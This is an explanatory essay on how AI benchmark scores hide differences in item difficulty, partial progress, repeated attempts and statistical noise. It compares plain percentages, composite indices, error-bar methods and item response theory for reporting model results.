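# Honest reporting of partial progress on AI benchmarks whose items differ widely in difficulty

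## What a benchmark percentage leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 items, each requiring a short Python program. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, each requiring the model to fix a real fault reported in a software project. A grader, often another program, marks the answers, and the model's score is the share of items it solves. Companies quote scores when they release a model, and governments consider them when judging whether a model is dangerous.

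Every score is calculated from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a mark in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table a response matrix. A model's score is the sum of its row divided by the number of items, so all items have the same weight. On a 100-item benchmark, an item is worth one point whether nearly every model has solved it or only one has.

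Items in one benchmark can differ widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues reported their model Codex's chance of solving each of three example HumanEval problems in a single try. Codex had a 90% chance of adding 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of unscrambling text that another function had scrambled. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines, has a similar spread. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports item difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67, with a median of 0.41, estimated from the answers of 29 models. On the simplest scale of this kind, a model with an even chance of solving the median item would solve the easiest item about 92 times in 100 and the hardest about once in 200.

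### One hundred items, two models

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which its creators judged 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 very hard. Two models both score 60%.

| Items | Model A solves | Model B solves | A, if it gains five here | B, if it gains five here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) | 59 (98%) | 50 (83%) |
| 30 medium | 6 (20%) | 13 (43%) | 11 (37%) | 18 (60%) |
| 10 very hard | 0 (0%) | 2 (20%) | 5 (50%) | 7 (70%) |
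| Score | 60% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

Model A is fairly dependable on easy items but has solved none of the very hard ones. Model B fails a quarter of the easy items and solves a fifth of the very hard ones.

Suppose A gains five points, which raises its headline score to 65% whichever items they come from. If they come from easy items, A's failures there drop from six to one. That matters a good deal to anyone who wants to leave A unattended, but hardly at all to anyone curious about its limits. Five more medium items would nearly double A's success rate in that group. Five more very hard items would raise its success rate there from zero to half, which would be the most important result in the table.

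*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two real models that both score 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. One does better on the harder items and the other on the easier ones, with difficulty estimated from which models solve each item. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration. Across the models they studied, the plain score correlates at 0.96 to 0.99 with an estimate of ability that accounts for item difficulty, so a percentage usually puts models in roughly the right order. Ranking by that estimate instead moved 23% to 31% of models more than ten places, though ten places is a small shift among more than 3,000 models.

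Which of A and B comes out ahead depends on the mix of items. Give the three groups equal weight and B leads by 46% to 37%. For a buyer whose work is nine-tenths easy and one-tenth medium, A leads by 83% to 72%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put this in general form. Write s(z) for a model's chance of solving an item of difficulty z. On a benchmark of n items with difficulties z₁ to zₙ, the expected score is

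$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i),$$

which depends on the model through s and on the benchmark's authors through the choice of the zᵢ. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks from models' results and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They then measured how far, on average, the items would have to move to be evenly spread. In 10 of the 25 the answer was at least a tenth of the whole range. The cut-off of a tenth is their own, and an uneven mix does no harm if it matches what the reader cares about. Few readers can check whether it does.

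HumanEval has 164 items, but none of them fall within about 16% of its difficulty range. A model could improve a lot on problems of that difficulty and its score would barely change.

A percentage also doesn't show how much chance affected the score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of AI-evaluation bodies, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for a score of 60% gives roughly 50% to 69%. Scores also vary between runs on the same items. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.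 A five-point gain may therefore come from solving some of the hardest items, from fixing failures on the easiest, or from chance.

### Three kinds of partial progress

People use "partial progress" for three things: solving some items out of many, completing some of the steps within one item, and solving a weaker version of an item. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, researchers have scored CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in all three ways: by whole tasks solved without help, by the share of steps completed, and by tasks solved with the intermediate steps laid out as guidance, which makes each task a weaker version of the original. In mathematics, solving a weaker version might mean proving only a special case of a conjecture.

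A benchmark percentage can hide partial progress or make it look the same as solved items. Suppose model A solves 60 items on a 100-item benchmark and gets halfway through each of ten very hard ones without finishing any. If the grader counts only whole items, A scores 60%. If the grader gives credit for steps, A scores 65%, the same score it would get by solving five of the very hard items and making no progress on the other five.

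Chen and colleagues faced this choice with APPS, an older set of programming problems. "Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS", the paper that introduced the set, had reported both the share of problems solved and the share of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program's behaviour) passed. It included the second figure because so few programs were fully correct that the first was mostly noise. Chen and colleagues chose not to use the second figure. Both decisions are defensible. A program that passes six tests out of seven is still wrong, but when every model scores close to zero, partial credit may be the only sign of progress.

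### How many tries

Model A's 60% also doesn't show how many attempts the model had at each item. The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over the items. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k for one item is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the three HumanEval problems above, the average is 36% with one try. With a hundred tries, the first two are almost certain to be solved and the third has a 39% chance, so the same model averages about 80%.

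In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore made n attempts at each problem (they used 200), counted the c that succeeded, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include none of the successes. With one success in 200 attempts and k = 100, the answer is exactly one half, whereas the simpler formula gives 39%.

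*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the method requires attempts to be independent draws from the model, and warns against counting the test cases within one submission as separate attempts. Someone must also be able to recognise the right answer. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of problems when given a hundred tries at each. When Chen and colleagues took only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%.

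Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has a pass^3 of only about 42%. Its pass@3 is above 98%. According to the same guide, when a leading model fails an item on every one of many tries, the most likely cause is a broken item. A row of zeros among the very hard items is therefore a reason to check those items before drawing conclusions about the model.

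### When the scores bunch together

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they are only indistinguishable, the term is stagnation. Suppose every leading model solves all the easy and medium items on the 100-item benchmark and none of the ten very hard ones. They all score 90%, and the benchmark looks saturated even though its most interesting items remain unsolved.

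Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated. Their index rises as the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models shrinks relative to the statistical noise in their scores. The count of 29 depends on how they compute that noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of items. When they changed that rule, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from least to most saturated was much more stable. They also point out that saturation can be good news if the benchmark was sound and the models have mastered the task. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* names GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a test that lasted unusually long and is now clearly saturated.

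### Who reads the figure

A buyer wants to know how well a model will do the buyer's own work, and whether it will succeed every time. A buyer with routine work would therefore favor model A and use pass^k as the measure. Ryan Burnell, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* that a bar-exam result in the 90th percentile is not enough to decide whether to rely on a system for legal work, because the questions it failed may be the ones that matter or come up most.

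Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists some questions forecasters want to answer, including whether AI can move from narrow tasks to whole jobs, whether it can do AI research, and whether progress has sped up. For that they need figures that are comparable from year to year, and benchmarks with enough unsolved items to show a change.

Safety officials care most about the hard items because they may have to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards apply. For that decision, B's two very hard items matter more than anything in the easy group. The number of attempts also matters. The AAIMES Network distinguishes performance in a single trial from performance when a user phrases the same request in hundreds of ways, as someone intent on misuse might. A's zero on the very hard items is reassuring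 only if the testers tried hard to get A to solve one.

One percentage cannot serve all these people. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article published in *Science* in April 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues asked researchers to publish the result for every item, along with details of the item. Their leading example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Another was BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, where a plain average gives a task on sports as much weight as one on causal reasoning. They also asked for breakdowns by whatever features affect performance and for benchmarks built to vary those features. They conceded that labelling items takes labour and that small subsets of the data can show false patterns. Their most quoted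 figure, that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, comes from a 2018 survey and describes the field as it was then.

Practice has changed slowly since then. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, had to use average scores because results on individual items were unavailable for many of the benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) repeats the 2023 demand and adds an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. With this archive available, storage and formatting, at least, are no longer much of a reason to withhold item-level results.

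People who agree that a percentage leaves things out still disagree about what to report, and there are roughly four views. Some would keep one overall score because it is simple, familiar and easy to compare. Others would use item response theory, a family of statistical models that uses the record of which AI models solved which items to place both on a common scale of ability and difficulty. A third group would sort items into tiers by difficulty label and report a separate result for each tier. A fourth would list every item attempted and whether it was solved.

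## The case for one overall score

The main argument for an overall percentage, even though it leaves a lot out, is that it limits developers' ability to choose which results readers see. If a benchmark's authors fix the items and the rule for adding them up before any model takes the test, a company with a disappointing result can't replace it with a more flattering one afterwards. Otherwise, in the hundred-item example, model A's developer could advertise the easy items, where A leads, and model B's developer could advertise the very hard ones, where B leads. Both advertisements would be true, but a customer who read them still wouldn't know which model did better overall.

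Chance makes this worse. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good one on 20 separate subsets, using the usual 5% significance test each time. The chance that at least one subset will seem to favour the company's model is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). With one overall comparison, agreed in advance, the chance is 2.5%.

Equal weights also make the score easy to check, because anyone who has the marks can count them without software or a theory of difficulty. Adding a new model to the table leaves the older scores unchanged, whereas ability estimates usually shift a little whenever someone refits them to include one.

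### What rankings can support

The best evidence for this view comes from image recognition. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that machine-learning researchers broke the statistical rules from the start by putting test items on the internet instead of locking them away. The benchmarks drove progress anyway. Hardt's explanation is that models keep the same ranking from one dataset to another, even though their accuracies change.

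Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. *ImageNot* (2024), which Hardt co-wrote, is the strictest test of whether rankings carry over, using a dataset of noisy web images built to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. The main model designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on these images, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier ones by about the same relative amount. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than accuracies, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

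This argument defends the overall score only as a way to compare models. If Hardt is right, a score of 60% means little by itself, but the fact that B beat A on the same items is informative and may well hold elsewhere. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) similarly found that the order of language models was more stable than the distances between them, using ability estimates rather than plain averages. The paper estimated how fast AI services were getting cheaper after accounting for quality. Leaving out benchmarks suspected of having leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (an agreement of 0.998, where 1 is identical), but it changed the estimated fall in price by 0.49 log points a year, when the whole estimated fall was only 0.73.

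Hardt doesn't think the ImageNet result fully transfers to language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a language model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it had more training relevant to the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. He also warns about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change how the top models rank.

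Adding a model to a comparison can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model P beats model Q on three tasks out of five, and each model gets a point for every rival it beats on each task. P leads by 3 to 2. Now add a weak model, R, which comes last on those three tasks but comes between Q and P on the other two. Q now leads by 7 to 6, though neither P's nor Q's results have changed. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) places this problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one, where Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets every reasonable requirement.

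A plain average of scores avoids this particular trap because P's average doesn't depend on R, which is a point in favour of averaging. But averaging requires all the scores to be in units that someone is willing to add together.

### An index made from nine tests

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, is probably as good an example as any of a composite score that people use. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for a quarter. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

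Six models led at least one of the nine tests, so a buyer who looked only at the separate results would have six winners to choose from. The index at least gives the buyer a shortlist. But a model's score can vary with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 got 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

The index doesn't weight all items equally either. Most of its tests weight their own items equally, but the tests vary greatly in size. Dividing each test's weight by the item count that Artificial Analysis publishes gives the most that one item can add to the index.

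| Test | Items | Weight | Index points per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy part (factual recall) | 3,000 | 10% | 0.003 |

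One physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions or 75 factual recall questions, a weighting that may be sensible but is a judgement.

Combining scores in different units is also a problem. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, produces an Elo rating based largely on head-to-head comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that models added later can't change it, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. With this scaling, a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 4,000 instead would halve that, and the data provide no reason to prefer either divisor.

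The items behind an overall score are not always fixed in advance. Artificial Analysis changed the tests or weights in its index in June, twice in September and again in October 2026. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major model launches, but that the frontier was moving too fast to wait any longer. It dropped GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, as saturated. These changes are reasonable, but they mean that a score of 50 in August and a score of 50 in November measure different things.

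Under version 4.3, the leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Under version 5 the gap was 12 points, though the weights of the open model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released. The gap widened when the tests changed, and CritPt shows one way this can happen. The index uses 40 of CritPt's 70 questions, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. For any two models that solve all 30, dropping them can't change who is ahead, but it multiplies the gap by 70/40, or 1.75. GPT-6 Astra's 11-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard subset would be about 6 points on the full set, if both solve every dropped question. Hardt would predict that the ranking stays the same while the size of the gaps changes. To track progress over time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate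 Progress Index on one continuous scale.

Sixty percent of the version 5 score comes from tests with private items or withheld answers. This makes it much harder to prepare a model for the specific questions, but it also means outsiders can't easily recompute the score and have to trust the firm's grading. I doubt a score can be both fully protected against such preparation and fully checkable by outsiders.

 

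### What an error bar measures

Companies have long competed for the highest benchmark score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to treat benchmark results as experiments, using methods that other sciences had used for decades. The basic quantity is the standard error, the typical distance between the score from one run of a test and the average over many repetitions. An error bar usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, giving a 95% confidence interval.

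A tester can repeat a benchmark by giving the model the same items again or by drawing new items of the same kind. These two methods can give very different results when the items differ widely in difficulty.

Take a model that solves each of 50 items with probability 0.99 and each of another 50 with probability 0.01. Its expected score is 50%. One attempt at an item with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for both kinds of item. If the tester repeats the same 100 items, and attempts are independent, the variances add up and

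$$SE_{\text{same items}} = \frac{\sqrt{100 \times 0.0099}}{100} \approx 0.010,$$

or about 1 point.

Now suppose the 100 items are a random draw from a large population, half easy and half hard. An attempt at a randomly drawn item succeeds with probability 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and

$$SE_{\text{new items}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. Miller splits this variance in two. The part due to the choice of items is 0.49² = 0.2401, because every item's success probability is 0.49 away from the average. The part due to luck on a given item is 0.0099. Together they make 0.25. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the possibility that another draw would contain, say, 45 easy items or 55.

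More attempts barely help. With ten attempts at every item, the first standard error falls to 0.3 points and the second only to 4.9.

A model with an even chance on every one of 100 items also scores about 50%, but its standard error is 5 points on either reading. The usual formula for right-or-wrong items, √(s(1 − s)/n), uses only the score s and the number of items n, so it gives 5 points for both models. For the first model, that is five times too large as a forecast of how much the score will vary on the same items.

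Neither figure covers every possible source of error. The 5 points are based on a random draw of items, but benchmark authors hardly ever choose items at random. They also don't account for wrong answer keys or leaked items.

Miller also showed that the usual formula can understate the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model tends to get questions on the same passage right or wrong together. Accounting for this tripled the standard error in a test of Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34. Miller advises comparing two models item by item, because models tend to do badly on the same items and much of the noise cancels. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 1,000 items.

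Several tests in the Intelligence Index are much smaller than that. By the usual formula, the three smallest in the table above would alone give Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58 a standard error of up to 1.3 points as an estimate of its performance on tasks of the same kind, though repeated attempts reduce this somewhat. Its one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

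### These items, or items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of items and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all the items the set might have contained. The best estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their error bars differ.

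A small change to the example shows why the names matter. Suppose a second model matches the first except that it has learned three of the hard items, which it solves with probability 0.99. It leads by 2.9 points, which is just significant on these 100 items, where the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. For the wider population, the standard error is 2.2 points even with Miller's item-by-item comparison, so the lead is not significant. The second model is better at this benchmark, but the result doesn't settle whether it is better at the kind of work the benchmark represents.

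Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2),$$

where p is the chance that model m solves item i, θ is the model's capability and b is the item's difficulty. The method treats difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with spread τ, and estimates them together with the capabilities from all the models' results. Averaging p over the bell curve then gives generalized accuracy. Item response theory starts from much the same equation.

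The researchers tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond much too wide, as in the example. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid but wider than necessary. Repeated attempts narrowed the intervals and the mixed model narrowed them further, while the central estimates stayed similar. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

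The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for these models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next than on Formal Fallacies, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. This is a mild version, in real data, of the contrast between the 0.99-and-0.01 model and the coin-flipper.

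The extra precision depends on more assumptions. The 0.99-and-0.01 example would badly violate the assumption that difficulties follow a bell curve, since its difficulties sit in two clumps with nothing in between. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that a failed check can expose a flaw in the benchmark.

Others had already extended Miller's work. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that error bars and simple significance tests need more data than expensive tests of AI agents can provide. For example, the usual formula gives Model A's zero out of ten on the very hard items a standard error of exactly zero, yet a model with a one-in-four chance on each item would also score zero about 6% of the time. HiBayES fits a layered statistical model in which results on one group of tasks inform the estimates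 for related groups (partial pooling), and according to the paper it can handle fewer than 20 data points. The user has to choose starting assumptions and check that the fit has worked, so nobody can recompute the result by hand.

Luettgau and colleagues also ask what to do if the threshold for concern is 25% and a model scores 24.9%. Even with 1,000 items, the standard error near that score is about 1.4 points, so 24.9% and 25.1% are the same result for practical purposes.

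Rankings should be read with the same care. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for Miller's methods, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Hardt's claim that order carries over is safest for models whose scores are some distance apart.

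### Equal weights are a judgement too

The main objection is that equal weights aren't neutral. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) makes this point about averages across tasks, which treat every task's measure as the same kind of thing, and it applies just as well to items. In the hundred-item example, easy work counts for six times as much as very hard work, and weighting the three groups equally would break the tie in B's favour. The benchmark's designers may have wanted that mix, or they may have found easy items quicker to write.

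A defender of the single score can admit this and reply that every scoring rule contains a judgement, so what matters is when people made it and whether others can see it. A count fixed in advance treats all models alike, including ones that don't exist yet. Weighting items by difficulty requires estimating difficulty first, and the estimate depends on which models were in the sample, so an interested party has more to adjust. The choice also usually has little effect on how models rank, as Li and colleagues found when they compared plain scores with ability estimates.

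The reply works well for someone choosing between models this month, provided their scores aren't close. It works less well for anyone who cares about the size of a gap, because the mix of items largely determines that size, or when the mix changes after results are in, as it did with CritPt. But critics who think a very hard item should count for more than an easy one have to say how much more, and on what basis.

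## The case for a common scale of ability and difficulty

With item response theory (IRT), evaluators can decide how much each item should count from the record of which models solved which items. IRT comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare candidates who took different exams. An item's difficulty on an IRT scale is its difficulty for the AI models tested.

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, uses the equation behind Keller and colleagues' mixed model. Written as the chance P that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b, it is

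$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e raised to the power θ − b, where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on every item. One example is a model that improves from an ability of 0 to 1, tested on three items with difficulties of −2, 0 and 4.

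| Item difficulty | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 1 | Points gained | Odds before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 | 7.4 → 20.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.0 → 2.7 |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 3 | 0.018 → 0.050 |

This improvement would raise the score by 23 points on a benchmark made only of medium-difficulty items. On one made only of hard items, the score would rise by 3 points, and most readers would conclude that the model had barely changed. The gain is one unit on the IRT scale in both cases, which is the main reason to use it.

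The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so whoever fits the statistical model has to choose a zero, often the average ability. Readers can't interpret an ability of 1 without knowing which AI models and items were used in the fit.

IRT can also compare models that took different tests, because its formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Suppose one company runs its model on 50 items of difficulty −2 and reports 88%, while another runs its model on 50 items of difficulty 4 and reports 5%. The formula puts the second model's ability about one unit higher. This works only if some other models took both sets of items, because otherwise the two sets of difficulties aren't on the same scale. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that plain averages rank systems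 wrongly when many results are missing and the items differ widely in difficulty, and that IRT recovers the right order. The simulated data came from an IRT formula, as the paper acknowledges, so the conditions were ideal for IRT.

### What a hard item is worth

Many people expect IRT to give extra credit for hard items. The Rasch model gives none when all the models take the same items. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of solved items equals the actual number:

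$$\sum_j P_j(\theta) = \text{number of items solved}.$$

The right side of the formula contains only the number of items solved, so a model that solves any two of the three items above gets an ability of about 2.1. Models A and B from the hundred-item example, which solved 60 each, would tie on this scale as they do on the percentage. B's success on two very hard items is evidence of high ability, but its extra failures on easy items are evidence of low ability, and the two cancel exactly in this formula.

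The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

For an item of difficulty 0, as ability goes from −1 to 1, the chance of success rises from 12% to 88% if the discrimination a is 2, but only from 38% to 62% if a is 0.5. The estimated ability now depends on the sum of the discriminations of the solved items, so an item with a = 2 counts four times as much as one with a = 0.5. Difficulty still doesn't affect the weighting. B would come out ahead of A only if the very hard items separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than the easy items did. If several of the very hard items had wrong answer keys, A might well come out ahead.

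*Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, explains that equally accurate models can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. It warns that readers will misinterpret such differences unless evaluators make clear that they have changed the definition of capability. Popular explanations tend to get the reason for these differences wrong. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Vidal compared Claude Opus 4.1, which answered 245 of 337 questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 247. Their fitted abilities were almost one standard deviation apart. Vidal explained the gap by contrasting right answers to harder questions with right answers to easier ones, but under the two-parameter formula that holds only if the harder questions were also more discriminating.

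Two further parameters deal with luck and with faulty items. The guessing rate, c, is the chance of success for a model with no relevant ability, perhaps 25% on a question with four options. The upper limit, d, is the chance for a model of unlimited ability, which may fall short of 100% if the question is ambiguous. The four-parameter formula is

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With a guessing rate of 25%, a = 1 and no upper limit, the chance of solving the item of difficulty 4 rises from 26% to 29% as ability rises from 0 to 1, so the item provides even less information about the improvement than before. Difficulty now affects the weights, but in the opposite direction from what most people expect. A right answer on an item far above a model's level counts for less because it may be a guess, and a wrong answer on an item far below its level counts for less because it may be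 a slip. In the example, B solved two of the ten very hard items, which is fewer than the 2.5 that blind guessing would solve on average if each item had four options.

### How the numbers are fitted

The abilities and item parameters are unknown beforehand, so the software looks for the values that make the observed marks most probable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) explains a flaw in estimating all of them at once. Each additional model adds another unknown ability, so the errors in the item estimates don't shrink to zero however many models are added.

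The usual remedy is marginal maximum likelihood. It treats the models' abilities as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over that distribution to estimate the item parameters. It then holds those parameters fixed and estimates each model's ability. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples many plausible sets of values, which is slow but gives a measure of uncertainty. Variational inference approximates the same result faster.

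A model that solves every item has no finite best-fitting ability, because a higher value always fits slightly better. Most fits therefore include a prior, a starting assumption that extreme values are unlikely.

### Choosing items near a model's level

An item reveals little about a model's ability if the model is almost certain to solve it or almost certain to fail it. Statisticians measure how much an item reveals by its Fisher information, which is a²P(1 − P) for the two-parameter model. This is greatest when difficulty equals ability, which makes P one half. For a model of ability 0, the three items in the table above have information of 0.105, 0.25 and 0.018. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total information. Reducing it to 0.3 for this model would take about 45 items of difficulty 0, or about 630 of difficulty 4.

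In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted the choice of items to each model during the test. They first fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using public results from 102 language models. Their program then gave a new language model the item that was most informative at its current estimated ability, updated the estimate, and repeated these steps until it reached a set number of items.

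They tested the method on saved versions of six models from successive points in training, covering 2,802 combinations of version and benchmark. To check whether the estimates held beyond a single benchmark, they used them to predict each model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 items per benchmark, the predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, against 20.0 for another way of choosing 10 items. The jumps in the estimates from one saved version to the next also shrank by more than half. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, the method beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items. But its advantage depends on the method it is compared with, and one that used 143 items per benchmark came within 0.1 of a place of its accuracy.

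Measuring ability instead of accuracy improved predictive power, and the choice of items made the results steadier. Many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. These results are useful to a laboratory monitoring its own model's training, but they provide little evidence about comparing leading models on new and very hard items, because the largest model tested had 65 billion parameters and the benchmarks were old.

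### Twelve models and 41,871 items

IRT needs many test-takers. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, reports that some experts accept 200 people for a two-parameter fit to human results, while others want 500. AI benchmarks usually have thousands of items but only a few dozen models as test-takers.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the four-parameter formula to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using a method called PSN-IRT. PSN-IRT trains two neural networks, one to estimate each model's ability and the other to estimate each item's four parameters. The formula combines these estimates into a predicted chance of success, and training adjusts both networks to bring the predictions closer to the marks. PSN-IRT predicted 80% of unseen marks correctly, against 72% for ordinary maximum likelihood.

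No benchmark did well on every measure. TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems, had the hardest items but ranked second to last on discrimination. GPQA Diamond had the most Fisher information but the worst discrimination. Even in the harder benchmarks, many items were too easy for the best models. Some had a difficulty of about 1 while the top abilities exceeded 3, so the Rasch formula gives the best models at least an 88% chance of answering them correctly. Zhou and colleagues also found signs that many items had leaked into training data.

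PSN-IRT estimates each item's four parameters from at most 12 right-or-wrong marks, one from each model. Twelve marks can form only 4,096 different patterns, so the great majority of the 41,871 items must have the same pattern as some other item, and items with the same pattern cannot be distinguished from the data. The models also form two clusters, since Zhou and colleagues deliberately added four weak models to eight strong ones. If all the strong models solve an item and all the weak ones fail it, its difficulty could be almost anywhere in the gap between the groups. Its discrimination has no finite best value, because a steeper curve always fits slightly better. PSN-IRT still gives a single value for each parameter, though *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) has since added estimates of the uncertainty.

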